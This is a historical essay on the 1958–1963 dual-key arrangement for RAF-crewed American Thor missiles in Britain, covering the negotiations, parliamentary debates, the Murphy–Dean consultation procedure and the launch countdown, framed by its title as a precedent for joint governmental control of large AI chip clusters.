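# Dual-key control of Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963, and what it implies for shared control of AI compute

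## How American missiles came to be held by British crews

Project Emily was the code name for the deployment of sixty American-built Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England between 1958 and 1963. The Royal Air Force (RAF) owned and manned the missiles, while United States officers kept the nuclear warheads. Both governments had to agree to a launch, and an officer from each had to turn a key. The arrangement is relevant to whether two governments could jointly authorise the use of the largest clusters of AI chips, so that neither could run them alone.

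### The missile and the law

Thor was a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 km). The US Air Force hired the Douglas Aircraft Company to build it in December 1955, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in rocketry. The United States was already developing an intercontinental missile, Atlas. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, a local history of the deployment, a shorter-range missile was expected to be ready sooner and could use most of the main systems being developed for Atlas.

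The drawback was that Thor could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, though it could strike deep inside Soviet territory from England. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, that he thought a missile of this range was of little value unless allies would provide launching sites.

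An ally could provide the bases and even the crews for American missiles, but American law did not allow it to have the warheads. Britain and the United States had merged their atomic bomb projects in 1943, and the British government expected the sharing to continue after the war. Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which classed nuclear information as restricted and barred officials from passing it even to allies. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In August 1954 Congress loosened the act slightly. American officers could now tell an ally how to carry and use an American weapon, including details such as its weight and dimensions, but not how to design or make one. The weapons had to stay in American custody, both legally and physically.

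The two air forces had already found a way to work within this rule. In the mid-1950s the RAF was about to have far more bombers than bombs. Britain had ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. Under a scheme called Project E, the United States agreed to supply the difference. Only American personnel would store and maintain the bombs, which would be kept under guard on RAF airfields, and British aircraft would carry them only after the president had released them. In December 1956 the head of the US Air Force, General Nathan Twining, suggested to the head of the RAF, Sir Dermot Boyle, that Britain receive Thor warheads on the same terms. Duncan Sandys, who became Minister of Defence the next month, had no objection.

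### The bargain

American officials began to sound out the British about Thor early in 1956. In July the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, raised it formally with Sir Walter Monckton, then Minister of Defence, and proposed sites in England. At that stage the British worried much more about cost and performance than about control. They considered fitting a British warhead, which would have removed the custody problem. But it would have been heavier, cutting the range to about 1,250 nautical miles, and the ministry's chief scientific adviser dismissed a missile of that range as useless. According to the historians Twigge and Scott in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, the Air Ministry also worried that buying Thor would put at risk Blue Streak, the longer-range missile that Britain was developing.

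In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France, acting with Israel, attacked Egypt after it had nationalised the Suez Canal, and American pressure forced them to stop. The crisis also halted the missile talks, and when they resumed, Thor had also become a means of mending relations between London and Washington.

*Memorandum for the Files* (Martin, 1957), an American record of Sandys's visit to Washington at the end of January 1957, shows how much that purpose mattered. Martin, a diplomat who attended for the State Department, watched the Air Force's acting research chief, Richard Horner, assure the British that the offer had no political strings and then accept their draft agreement before the State Department had commented on it. Martin objected that after Suez the United States might want to think before giving Britain "a completely free hand" with so powerful a weapon. When pressed on why the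 matter was so urgent, Horner conceded that the first missiles would be of doubtful military value. On 1 February the Deputy Secretary of Defense took the British draft to President Eisenhower, who turned it down. Eisenhower had not yet approved giving Britain the missiles, and he wanted nothing binding before the coming summit in Bermuda with the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

The memorandum is one official's irritated account, but it fits what followed. Martin had argued for this delay because he thought the missiles were probably the most significant step towards rapprochement that the United States could take, and so should be saved for the highest level. Meanwhile, the technical talks had found a problem that a summit could not settle. Planners wanted Thor to be able to fire fifteen minutes after a warning, but moving a missile and setting it on its launcher would take several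 hours. Martin noted that American custody of the nuclear component therefore raised difficulties. Project E centred on a guarded bomb store, which suited bombers much better than missiles.

Eisenhower and Macmillan reached their agreement in principle on 22 March 1957. One sentence of the communiqué, in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Following the Bermuda Conference* (1957), promised "certain guided missiles" for use by British forces. Eight months later, Sandys told the Commons in a written answer in Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, that no formal agreement existed beyond the Bermuda offer, so the Harrington Museum overstates the case when it calls Bermuda the final agreement. Thor did not yet work when the two leaders met at Bermuda. Its first four test flights failed, and the first success came in September 1957. When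 a Labour member asked Macmillan why Britain had accepted a weapon that was not in production, the reply, in Hansard (1957), was "Because it is the quickest way of getting them."

Macmillan defended the bargain most fully in the Commons on 1 April. That morning the *Daily Herald*, which was close to the Labour Party, had asked whether American control of the warheads meant that the president alone would decide when to launch the missiles, and at whom. Macmillan called the suggestion a lie. He said that the rockets would be British property and that only British personnel could fire them. The warheads would be under American control, as American law required, "and to that extent the Americans have a negative control" (Hansard, 1957).

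Negative control is a veto, the power to prevent a use but not to order one. Macmillan argued that each government would have a veto over Thor. He compared the missiles with the American bombers already based in Britain, which had American crews and American bombs. Britain's only safeguard against a use of the bombers that it opposed was a promise, dating from Clement Attlee's Labour government, that they would not go without British consent. With Thor, Britain would exercise its consent through British crews, and in this respect London had firmer control over the missiles than over the bombers.

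Some members were not persuaded. One called it "an intense humiliation" for a country to be trusted by its ally with a weapon but not the ammunition. Another asked whether a joint Anglo-American rocket was to replace the independent British bomber force. Macmillan answered that the rocket would supplement the bombers, and that Britain remained free to make its own warheads. The American veto would last only as long as Britain relied on American warheads.

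In February 1958 Sandys told the Commons that Britain was not planning a warhead for Thor and would concentrate on a more advanced, all-British rocket (Hansard, 1958). This ruled out a British warhead as a way around the American veto, which remained in place throughout the deployment.

### Sputnik and the question of American crews

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The same kind of rocket could carry a warhead between continents, and the American public was alarmed. Eisenhower's administration now needed missiles in Europe quickly, and it needed British cooperation to put them there. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, immediately saw an opportunity and hoped that Britain could "turn this in some way to our special advantage" (quoted in Twigge and Scott).

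The hurry had little to do with military usefulness. In National Security Council minutes that the human rights group ICAAD has put online, Vice President Richard Nixon predicted that Congress would press hard for a squadron in Europe by the end of 1958 for psychological reasons, even if the missiles were not fully proven. One of the weapon's American critics, whom Twigge and Scott cite, compared missiles standing in Europe within reach of a Soviet first strike to the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

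The advantage Caccia hoped for showed most clearly in the choice of crews. The original American plan was for 120 missiles in eight squadrons. The US Air Force would keep four squadrons, and Americans would at first man two of the four meant for the RAF. This was awkward for Macmillan. On 9 April 1957 a Labour member, Denis Healey, had asked whether the Americans might operate their own missiles from British soil. Macmillan answered that the only agreement so far concerned missiles for British forces (Hansard, 1957). His answer was accurate, but it did not rule out American-operated missiles in Britain.

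On 12 October, eight days after Sputnik, the Americans gave up the idea of stationing their own Thor squadrons in Britain because of political opposition there. The question of American-run missiles seems to have remained open, though. Twigge and Scott describe a British request, which their narrative places after Sputnik, for wording that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that the government was thinking at least as much about the House of Commons as about actual control of the missiles.

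Temporary American crews for the first missiles were harder to rule out, because the RAF had no trained crews. As late as 16 February 1958, the draft agreement provided for the US Air Force to man the first squadron if British training was not complete. Macmillan asked Eisenhower to remove the provision, and Eisenhower agreed. In his reply, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1958), Eisenhower also promised to do his best to keep American statements from mentioning the possibility. Two days after that letter, according to Hansard, Sandys assured the Commons that the American government had not asked for any facilities to man missiles in Britain. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the correspondence. In the end, RAF crews manned all the squadrons.

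The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958. It required a joint decision before any launch. The published text, the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), left the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control". A draft technical agreement from January 1958 had first set out how each government's veto would work physically. It proposed a dual-key system, in which a weapon can be used only if an officer from each government turns a separate key.

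### What each side wanted

Britain and the United States wanted Thor for different purposes. For Britain, it was a step towards a nuclear deterrent of its own. Thor would arrive some years before any British missile, the United States would pay for the rockets themselves, and the RAF would learn how to run a missile force. Macmillan was determined to "stay in the nuclear club", as the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts it in summarising its documents on the period. Those documents show that American officials concluded, correctly, that the British wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union by themselves if the United States failed to come to their aid.

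A missile with an American warhead could not serve as an independent British weapon. Britain would most need such a weapon if the United States refused to act, and in that case the American officer would not turn his key. Thor helped Britain towards independence only by giving it experience, an earlier start, and better relations with the one country that could help it further.

The American military saw the missiles mainly as an addition to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command for long-range nuclear forces, until the intercontinental missiles were ready. The missiles could serve that purpose without American crews. Sandys told the Commons that they would belong to Bomber Command, which ran Britain's nuclear bombers, and that Bomber Command was already coordinating its war plans with SAC's. As long as the two governments agreed about when to fight, SAC gained sixty RAF-crewed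 missiles within range of Soviet targets.

### The force

Sandys would not tell Parliament how many missiles were coming or exactly where they would go. People would see the sites, the minister said, "but they will not know whether they have seen them all". The RAF spread the missiles across twenty sites, with four main bases that each had four satellite stations on disused wartime airfields nearby. Each site had one squadron of three missiles, so a main base and its satellites had fifteen missiles between them, and about a thousand officers and men to run them.

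| Main base | Satellite stations | Launch sites completed |
|---|---|---|
| Feltwell, Norfolk | Shepherds Grove, Tuddenham, Mepal, North Pickenham | December 1958 |
| Hemswell, Lincolnshire | Bardney, Caistor, Coleby Grange, Ludford Magna | April 1959 |
| Driffield, Yorkshire | Catfoss, Carnaby, Breighton, Full Sutton | September 1959 |
| North Luffenham, Rutland | Harrington, Polebrook, Melton Mowbray, Folkingham | January 1960 |

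Each missile carried one 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The whole force had a combined yield of about 86 megatons.

The first Thor landed in England aboard an American transport aircraft at the end of August 1958 and reached Feltwell on 19 September, while the crews were still learning. More than 1,200 RAF men trained in the United States, and a British crew first fired a Thor in April 1959, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Bomber Command declared an initial operational capability that June.

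Sources differ on when the force was complete. The Harrington Museum lists the last seven squadrons as operational on 1 December 1959, but it also says the builders did not finish the North Luffenham sites until 28 January 1960, so the December date can have been little more than a formality for some of those squadrons. Twigge and Scott give a more believable date of April 1960 for full deployment. The complete force lasted less than three years before the first squadrons disbanded in January 1963, and the last missiles left their stations that August.

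## What the two governments promised each other

The agreement of 22 February 1958 is very short. Christian Herter, the American Under Secretary of State, sent Ambassador Caccia a note with a ten-clause memorandum attached, and Caccia accepted it the same day. The UK Government published the whole exchange in April. About half of the clauses concern who controlled the missiles, but none mentions keys or explains how the two governments would reach a decision in time. Officials worked that out in other papers, and Parliament did not see the most important of them.

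### Owners, crews and warheads

Under clause 3, Britain would own the missiles as soon as it could man and operate them. Clause 4 said that British personnel would do so once the Americans had trained them. A missile would therefore remain American property until the RAF could operate it. If Eisenhower had insisted on temporary American crews for the first squadron, Britain would have had American-owned missiles on its soil, with American crews and warheads.

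Removing that provision did not quite settle the matter. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, sent on 16 February, Macmillan wrote that if the missiles arrived before the crews were ready, "we can deal with it quietly between ourselves", but that there would be "hell to pay" if any official mentioned the possibility in public. In his reply, published by the U.S. Department of State, Eisenhower agreed to leave the details until later in the year, but added that the American military still thought it would have to man the first squadron initially. Both leaders knew that Clause 4, a promise about the permanent arrangement, might not describe the first few months.

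British ownership of the missiles was also limited. Clause 1 confined them to sites in the United Kingdom that both governments had approved. Under clause 5, Britain needed American agreement even to test-fire one of its own missiles in Australia. Clause 8 excluded the warheads from the definition of the missiles, so Britain would own the rockets but not the weapons they carried. The agreement bound the United States to provide warheads for the RAF's sixty missiles, but the warheads stayed in American custody, and nothing obliged Washington to release them for use.

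Clause 10 of the draft had the agreement running "indefinitely", but Macmillan wanted that word removed because it would help the government's critics. In the final text, the agreement ran for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. Until February 1963, then, Britain could refuse to launch the missiles, but neither government had the right to end the agreement on its own.

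### The argument over Article 5

Clause 7 has two sentences. One makes a launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The negotiators argued over the other, which concerns what the governments should bear in mind when they decide.

The Americans wanted the Thor agreement to refer to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the 1949 treaty that created NATO. Article 5 commits members to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, and to help by taking whatever action each thinks necessary, which may include force. Twigge and Scott recount that the Americans told the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, at a meeting in Ankara that there would be no deployment without this reference.

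They wanted to place the missiles within the alliance, although they had just accepted a chain of command that excluded it. In the draft technical agreement of January 1958, orders for Thor ran through SAC, not through NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. The Jupiters, similar missiles that went to Italy and Turkey, came under the NATO commander. Thor's only link to NATO was the mention in clause 7.

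The American draft spelled out the treaty obligation, saying that the governments would decide together, as they thought appropriate at the time, in light of their undertaking to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. A hurried reader could take this as a commitment to launch the missiles automatically if, for example, Norway were attacked, since that would count as an attack on Britain.

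Some members of Parliament already suspected something of the kind. On 12 February Konni Zilliacus, a Labour member, asked Sandys whether Britain had agreed in advance that the United States could use its bombers and missile bases in Britain whenever it judged that a NATO member had been attacked. "There is no such agreement," Sandys answered, according to Hansard. Zilliacus then cited Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's statement that the United States would not submit to foreign vetoes on measures in self-defence. Sandys suggested that he drop the matter. The denial was accurate, because even the American draft left the decision to both governments. But the exchange shows how critics would have read that draft if the government had published it.

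Four days later Macmillan sent Eisenhower a new version of the sentence. He conceded that a careful study of the American wording would not support the idea of an automatic launch, but he worried about less careful readers and saw no point in "provoking unnecessary discussion" of what Article 5 required. His version cited the article by number without describing it. The governments would decide first "in the light of the circumstances at the time", and only then "having regard to" their treaty undertaking. The first phrase matched the existing understanding on American bombers in Britain, which the negotiators had already used as a model for the technical agreement.

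Dulles and the Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, preferred their own draft but advised Eisenhower to accept Macmillan's because it kept the reference to Article 5. The final text included all of Macmillan's amendments. The change probably made little legal difference, since Article 5 lets each member choose what action to take, and a government could have refused to launch under either wording. But it gave Macmillan a clause he could defend in the Commons a few days later.

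### What Parliament heard

Macmillan had been fairly open about the American veto from the beginning. On 1 April 1957, the day he first spoke of "negative control", the Labour member Geoffrey de Freitas complained that the RAF's missiles would be unarmed until the American government chose to arm them, and that this would leave an important part of the air force less independent of Washington than Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan. Macmillan called this "quite fantastic" but did not dispute the point about arming (Hansard, 1 April 1957). The next day he declined to add anything until the two sides had worked out detailed arrangements (Hansard, 2 April 1957).

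On 9 April, again in Hansard, he repeated his statement about negative control and called it "absolutely untrue" that the president and not the British government would decide on a launch. He was strictly right, but a listener could still have concluded that Britain would make the decision and the Americans could only block it, although under clause 7 Britain, too, could only block a launch.

Sandys was clearer when he announced the agreement on 24 February 1958. He told the House that the missiles could be launched only by a "joint positive decision" of both governments (Hansard). The word "positive", which does not appear in clause 7, made the promise firmer. On Sandys's reading, each government had to say yes, whereas a "joint decision" alone could arguably include one in which a government had only been consulted or had not objected in time. He also stressed that he meant governments,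 not military commanders.

Sandys said much less about how this would work. When George Brown, who spoke for Labour on defence, asked about the machinery, Sandys promised "special arrangements" for rapid consultation but would not go into detail. Another member asked at what level the decision would be taken, and Sandys said it would be done in the same way as under the Attlee–Truman Agreement. Leslie Hale asked what those arrangements were, and Sandys repeated the phrase about both governments.

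Hale's question was a good one, because the Attlee–Truman understanding of 1951 set out only a principle. It made the use of the American air bases in Britain in an emergency a matter for joint decision in the light of the circumstances, but it did not specify who would speak to whom. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, traces the later consultation agreement to the British government's need to draw up its own first procedures for nuclear retaliation. Talks on fitting those together with the American procedures began only after Macmillan suggested them to Eisenhower on 24 April 1958, so in February Sandys seems to have been referring the House to arrangements that did not yet exist in any detail.

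The Labour member Frank Beswick argued more bluntly against the agreement, saying that British crews could operate the missiles only with US permission and that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the American authorities could decide. Sandys replied with a point about airfields. Beswick was right about the permission but wrong that the Americans alone could decide, because the RAF could prevent a launch.

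In the defence debate two days later, Sandys replied to the Leader of the Opposition, Hugh Gaitskell, who had called for Britain to have both "effective control" and an "effective veto" over the missile bases. Sandys said that with RAF crews, the missiles could not be launched without British consent (Hansard). This addressed the veto but not control, which Brown then took up. He said that the V-bombers, the RAF's own nuclear bombers, were entirely Britain's responsibility, but Thor would give the Americans a veto over part of Britain's deterrent for the first time.

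Brown was right about Thor but overstated Britain's control of the bombers. A president could withhold the American bombs supplied for British bombers under Project E, just as he could withhold a Thor warhead. In May 1958 British officials still described the whole medium bomber force as under the government's "sole control". Three weeks later they signed a paper acknowledging that the use of some of those aircraft would need a decision by both governments. Jones argues that the eventual agreement was highly significant for what it revealed about Britain's supposed nuclear independence.

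### Forty minutes and a telephone call

Reginald Paget, another Labour member, asked the most awkward question in the February debate. He could see how two governments might agree on a nuclear war that the West started, but he asked why ministers thought there would still be a British government to take part if the other side started it. Sandys replied that if nobody was left, nobody would have the problem.

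In private, British officials drew the same distinction. The British Embassy in Washington set out their thinking on 14 May in an aide-mémoire, *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal* (1958). If the Soviet Union attacked without strategic nuclear weapons and the West decided to use its own first, governments would have time for their usual consultation. But if Soviet nuclear forces were already on their way, radar warning might leave as little as forty minutes for the decision. The officials considered a surprise attack unlikely, but thought it prudent not to count on intelligence reports for more time.

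In those forty minutes, the head of Fighter Command, which ran the radar network, would alert the Air Ministry, Bomber Command and SAC's 7th Air Division in Britain. The Chief of the Air Staff would bring the bombers to immediate readiness and inform the prime minister, selected ministers and the chiefs of staff. The ministers and chiefs of staff would go straight to a meeting with the prime minister, and someone would arrange for him to speak to the president. The British would not make the final decision to retaliate until they had confirmation that an attack had begun.

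The bombers had some protection against delay because the Chief of the Air Staff could send them off before the politicians had decided, with orders not to fly beyond a set line without further instructions. SAC had a similar procedure. Thor's crews could run through much of the fifteen-minute countdown in advance and then hold, but a missile cannot wait in the air, so the leaders had to agree before launch.

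Even the forty-minute figure was temporary, because the officials had assumed that bombers were the main threat. They noted that once ballistic missiles took over, the warning would be shorter still and the two countries would need "different arrangements". Thor, itself part of the change from bombers to missiles, was due to begin arriving that summer.

Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean of the Foreign Office signed the resulting procedure on 7 June, in the US and UK Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958). Murphy sent it to Dulles the next day with a covering memorandum, *Joint Report to the President and Prime Minister* (1958). Historians call the procedure the Murphy–Dean agreement. It finally specified that the president and the prime minister would reach a "joint decision" by speaking personally with each other.

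After that conversation, each leader would give orders only to his own side. The prime minister would authorise the chairman of the British Chiefs of Staff Committee to carry out the war plans. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the president's authority, would carry out their own plans and state that the use of atomic weapons was authorised. The two governments would have no joint headquarters and issue no joint order. For Thor, the two chains of command would meet only at the launch site, where a British and an American officer each held a key.

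The two heads of government could decide quickly by telephone, but the procedure depended heavily on both being alive and reachable. Censors removed several paragraphs from the released version, mostly from the British annex, and these may have covered what to do if one leader was dead or could not be reached. Nothing in the released text allows one leader to decide for both, and if the call failed, the agreed procedure gave nobody the authority to launch.

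Paget's objection is therefore stronger against the missiles' value as a deterrent than against the British veto. A Soviet strike that killed the prime minister or cut the line to Washington could have prevented an authorised launch of Thor, but it would not have given the president Britain's share of the decision.

Parliament did not learn that the two governments had a secret procedure for carrying out the Thor agreement. In November 1958 John Biggs-Davison, a Conservative member, asked how the arrangements for controlling the missiles differed from those in the White Paper that ministers had published in February. Hansard records Sandys's reply that there had been "no change". The terms of the agreement were the same, but by then the secret procedure had existed for five months.

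### The limits of the British veto

The Murphy–Dean procedure covered three kinds of force in Britain: RAF bombers carrying American weapons, the RAF's Thors, and the American bombers of Strategic Air Command. The two governments planned to adapt it for the tactical bombers in Britain that they had committed to NATO. It did not apply to American nuclear forces outside Britain. The United States kept the right to move its air force units from British bases to another country.

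If a prime minister refused to let American bombers attack from Suffolk, the president could order them to a base abroad, where the promise to Britain no longer applied. Britain could therefore veto the use of its own territory, but not an American decision to fight a nuclear war. Read this way, the promise was compatible with what Dulles had said about foreign vetoes, since the United States could still defend itself from somewhere else.

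The Thor missiles belonged to Britain, stood on fixed launchers, and under clause 1 could not leave the country. On paper, the British veto over these sixty missiles was complete. But SAC could still have attacked the same targets with other weapons, so a prime minister who refused to launch Thor could keep Britain's missiles out of a war without preventing the war. The American veto was similarly limited, because it did not cover British bombs in British aircraft.

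| Nuclear force in Britain | Whose agreement an attack from Britain needed | What Britain itself could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| RAF bombers with British bombs | Britain's alone | Aircraft, crews and bombs |
| RAF bombers with American bombs | Both governments' | Aircraft and crews |
| Thor | Both governments' | Missiles and crews |
| SAC bombers | Both governments' | Neither aircraft, crews nor bombs |

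In his letter to Macmillan of 22 February, Eisenhower called the manning of the missiles "largely a technicality", because the two governments would have joint operational control whoever manned them, as they already did at the SAC bases. Macmillan had admitted that it was "quite illogical" for the public to object to American missile crews while tolerating American bomber crews.

This was a fair description of the promise. The wording for the bombers and for Thor was almost the same, and a president who kept his word would have needed British consent in either case. If he broke it, an American bomber crew could have taken off on American orders, but to launch a Thor he would have needed the help of an RAF officer who had received no British order. Macmillan valued the British crews partly for appearances, but they were also the safeguard behind his 1957 claim that Britain had firmer control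 over Thor than over the bombers.

In the early 1980s, as the United States prepared to station nuclear cruise missiles in Britain, opposition members of Parliament wanted a dual key like Thor's. Burr (2021), in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, describes how Margaret Thatcher's government decided not to ask for one and instead updated the Murphy–Dean agreement so that its promise of a joint decision covered firing the new missiles. Ministers feared that asking for a key would damage relations with Washington by implying that Britain needed to restrain the United States, when the real concern was whether the United States would be ready to defend its allies.

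The American negotiators wanted the NATO commander to be able to move the missiles off their base in an emergency without a joint decision, and the British agreed. In May 1983 President Reagan said in an interview that neither country would act independently of the other, adding, "This constitutes a sort of veto power, doesn't it?" Britain had no key, so that veto depended on the president keeping his word, as it had with the SAC bombers in 1958.

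## How a launch would have worked, key by key

Britain had its own key for Thor, but not for the later cruise missiles. How much control the key gave Britain depended on who sent the launch orders and when in the countdown each officer had to act.

### Two orders, one trailer

After the prime minister and the president had agreed by telephone, each would have sent an order down his own chain of command. Twigge and Scott take the two routes from a technical agreement between the air forces dated 26 June 1958. The British order would go from the Air Ministry to Bomber Command's headquarters, and then directly to the squadrons. The American order would go from SAC's headquarters to its 7th Air Division in Britain, and then directly to the squadrons. Both orders were to go out at the same time.

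According to the Harrington Museum, the RAF crew would receive a coded message from the prime minister, and the American officer working with them would receive a separate message, in a similar code, from the president. An RAF officer with a valid British order would presumably have learned of Washington's agreement only from the American officer in the same trailer.

According to the museum, both headquarters were at High Wycombe, in Buckinghamshire, where one bomb might have destroyed them together. Moving them apart would have gained little, because a launch needed both orders and the Soviet Union could have stopped it by destroying either headquarters. Bomber Command did plan for losing its own. Its operations room could reach every missile squadron by more than one route, and a subordinate formation could take over command, but the American chain had to be just as robust.

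The American officers at the sites knew little about the upper end of their chain of command. John Boyes, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 42* (2008), quotes one who was in direct contact with a command post at Hemswell and believed that the post was in contact with the 7th Air Division, which was in contact with SAC. The chain he described has one more link than the one in the technical agreement. He described most of it as "far up the chain" from him.

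The people handling the two orders could have talked to each other well before the orders reached the trailer. *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), a paper on British nuclear command by a former head of nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes consultation links between the two countries at every level, from the prime minister down to the operational units. This description covers American weapons in Britain over half a century and gives no details for Thor. Still, if London had refused to launch, American commanders would probably have known well before an authentication officer noticed that his RAF colleagues had no order.

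### The crew and their keys

The launch control officer ran the countdown and held the British key. He was usually a flight lieutenant from the General Duties Branch, which supplied the RAF's aircrew. The console operator beside him was usually a Master Aircrew, a rank equivalent to warrant officer. RAF technicians looked after the missiles and their equipment. The only American in the launch crew was the authentication officer, who checked the president's order and held the American key.

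They worked from a trailer that could be no more than 1,500 feet (457 metres) of cable from the launch pad, because Douglas had supplied the equipment as identical kits and the RAF could not lengthen the cables. The RAF added a small building next to the trailer, where the launch crew shared an office and a rest room with the American authentication officer, who was there to withhold his key if the president had not ordered a launch. The *RAF Feltwell Thor history* describes round-the-clock rosters on isolated sites, with the British and American officers working in harmony.

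RAF launch control officers wore their keys around their necks. American authentication officers normally locked theirs in a safe, but wore them during the Cuban missile crisis. If the key was in the safe, the officer would have had to get it out after his order arrived. He would have had time, because the crew did not need it until late in the countdown.

### The countdown

A Thor on standby lay horizontally in its shelter. Its power stayed on because the gyroscopes in its guidance system had to be kept at an exact temperature. The launch control officer started an automatic five-phase sequence by turning his key to START.

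| Phase | Main steps | Key | Hold at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks of equipment and target data; alignment of the guidance system | British key to START | None |
| 2 | Opening of the shelter; raising of the missile; entry of target data | None | Eight minutes before launch, without fuel |
| 3 | Loading of kerosene and liquid oxygen; second check of valves and target data | None | Two minutes before launch, with fuel |
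| 4 | Switch to the missile's own power; test of the engine's steering; check of target selection | American key from "Peace" to "War" | None |
| 5 | Topping up of liquid oxygen; pressurising of the tanks; engine start | None | None |

The third phase was the most demanding. The pumps had roughly six minutes to load some 44 tonnes of propellant, which made up about 98,000 of the missile's 110,000 pounds at launch.

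The table follows the Harrington Museum's account of when the keys were turned. George Stalker, a former launch control officer who described the sequence to Twigge and Scott, remembered much the same mechanical steps but gave a different timing for the keys. He said the crew received authenticated launch codes in phase 5, then turned the keys and started the engine.

Starting the countdown fifteen minutes before launch probably did not commit Britain to launching, though the museum's version could suggest that it did and that the United States committed itself only at the end. RAF crews regularly ran practice countdowns in which they loaded liquid oxygen and diverted the kerosene into a tanker, so starting a countdown cannot have required a launch order from the prime minister. Perhaps the British key started the sequence in both exercises and war, and the crew needed an authenticated order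 before the last phase. Stalker may have been describing that final authorisation, or may have compressed two steps into one. In both versions, the American key came near the end.

If the museum has the order right, an RAF crew could have raised and even fuelled a missile without the American key, because both holds came before the step that needed it. Clause 7 of the agreement covered the decision to launch, but not the preparations. In September 1959 a Labour member, Warbey, asked how far British commanders could order Thor to fifteen minutes' readiness without instructions from either government. According to Hansard, Sandys replied that the question seemed to be "based on a misunderstanding" and that he had nothing useful to add to earlier statements. Those statements had been about launches, so his reply did not answer Warbey's question.

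### What the American key did

Twigge and Scott write that the British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Boyes agrees, but says more cautiously that the American key "initiated arming". If the American key did nothing else, an RAF crew could have launched a Thor without American consent, but the warhead would not have exploded.

Other accounts describe a lock on the launch itself. According to the Harrington Museum, the countdown would not proceed to launch until the American officer had turned his key to arm the warhead. The *RAF Feltwell Thor history* says the American officers held a second key "to free the missile for launch". Air Commodore E. M. Donaldson wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in August 1962 that Thor could not be fired without American permission, and that an American officer at each base had a key to unlock it (reproduced in *Scrapbook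 2*, 1962).

These accounts do not really contradict each other. The museum gives the key both functions, and neither Twigge and Scott nor Boyes says that a crew could have launched an unarmed missile. Twigge and Scott were considering whether a British crew could have got around the American veto, and that depended on arming. An electrical interlock that stopped the countdown until the switch read "War" would explain all the descriptions.

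The evidence that the key armed the warhead is better than the evidence for the interlock. Historians had testimony from RAF officers that the key armed the warhead, including a report of an accident in which a man leaned on the American keyway and armed a Thor. The evidence for the interlock comes from a local museum, a station history and a newspaper, none of which cites a technical manual. A journalist might write that a key "unlocked" a missile when it only armed the warhead. It seems more likely than not that the interlock existed, but a wiring diagram could prove otherwise.

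Turning the key was not enough to arm the warhead. According to the museum's description of the flight, the guidance system sent a final arming signal along with the commands to shut down the engines, usually about 160 seconds after launch. The key presumably allowed that later signal to take effect, which would fit Boyes's word "initiated".

The difference between the two accounts matters because the two governments cared about different things. American law covered the warhead, and a key that controlled arming would have let the Americans decide whether to use it. The 1958 agreement was broader, since it required a joint decision "to launch these missiles", armed or not. If the key only armed the warhead, nothing in the equipment would have stopped the British from launching an unarmed missile without American agreement.

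An unarmed launch would also have been dangerous. The Soviet Union would have seen a missile coming from England and could not have known that the warhead was inert. It might well have retaliated before the missile landed, quite possibly against the United States as well as Britain. The missile would have delivered an American thermonuclear weapon, or what was left of one, to Soviet territory. An American veto over the explosion but not the launch would not have kept the United States out of a war that Britain had started.

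The British key's function is clearer. All the accounts agree that the RAF started the countdown, and without a countdown the missile stayed horizontal and unfuelled in its shelter. If the American officer had turned his key alone, he might have armed the warhead, but the missile could not have launched.

### How long the leaders had

The plan allowed fifteen minutes from the start of the countdown to launch. In a newsreel in the Learning on Screen collection, the commentator told cinema audiences that the RAF could raise, fuel and launch the rockets in that time. By August 1961 the actual time was 13 to 14 minutes. Stalker recalled that missiles in the Driffield group could later be fuelled while they were being raised, which cut the time to nine minutes. Boyes writes that a modification to speed up fuelling was still on its way in October 1962, so most of the force may never have had it.

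These times applied only to missiles that were ready to begin. Under the first readiness plan, from July 1960, the RAF kept 40 of the 60 missiles at 30 minutes' readiness and another 10 within six hours. The rest needed a day or two. From October 1961, at least 65 per cent of the force had to be at 15 minutes' readiness.

The holds were meant to give the leaders more time. In August 1959 Hudleston, the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff, wrote to Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, that the Air Ministry was urgently considering how to bring "the political machinery into line with the readiness of the weapon". Hudleston suggested bringing Thor to the eight-minute hold when the bombers took off under orders to turn back unless told to continue. If possible, some missiles would go on to the two-minute hold. The leaders would launch Thor when they decided not to recall the bombers, which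 Hudleston called "one and the same decision".

At the first hold, the missile stood upright without fuel. Boyes writes that it could have stayed that way for some hours, although the crew would have had to keep checking its aim because the gyroscopes drifted. Anyone could see the sites from outside, so raising the missiles would have shown the public, and presumably the Soviet Union, that Britain was preparing to launch. The nominal eight minutes may have been a slight overestimate, since the Harrington Museum says that on average timings, just over six minutes remained.

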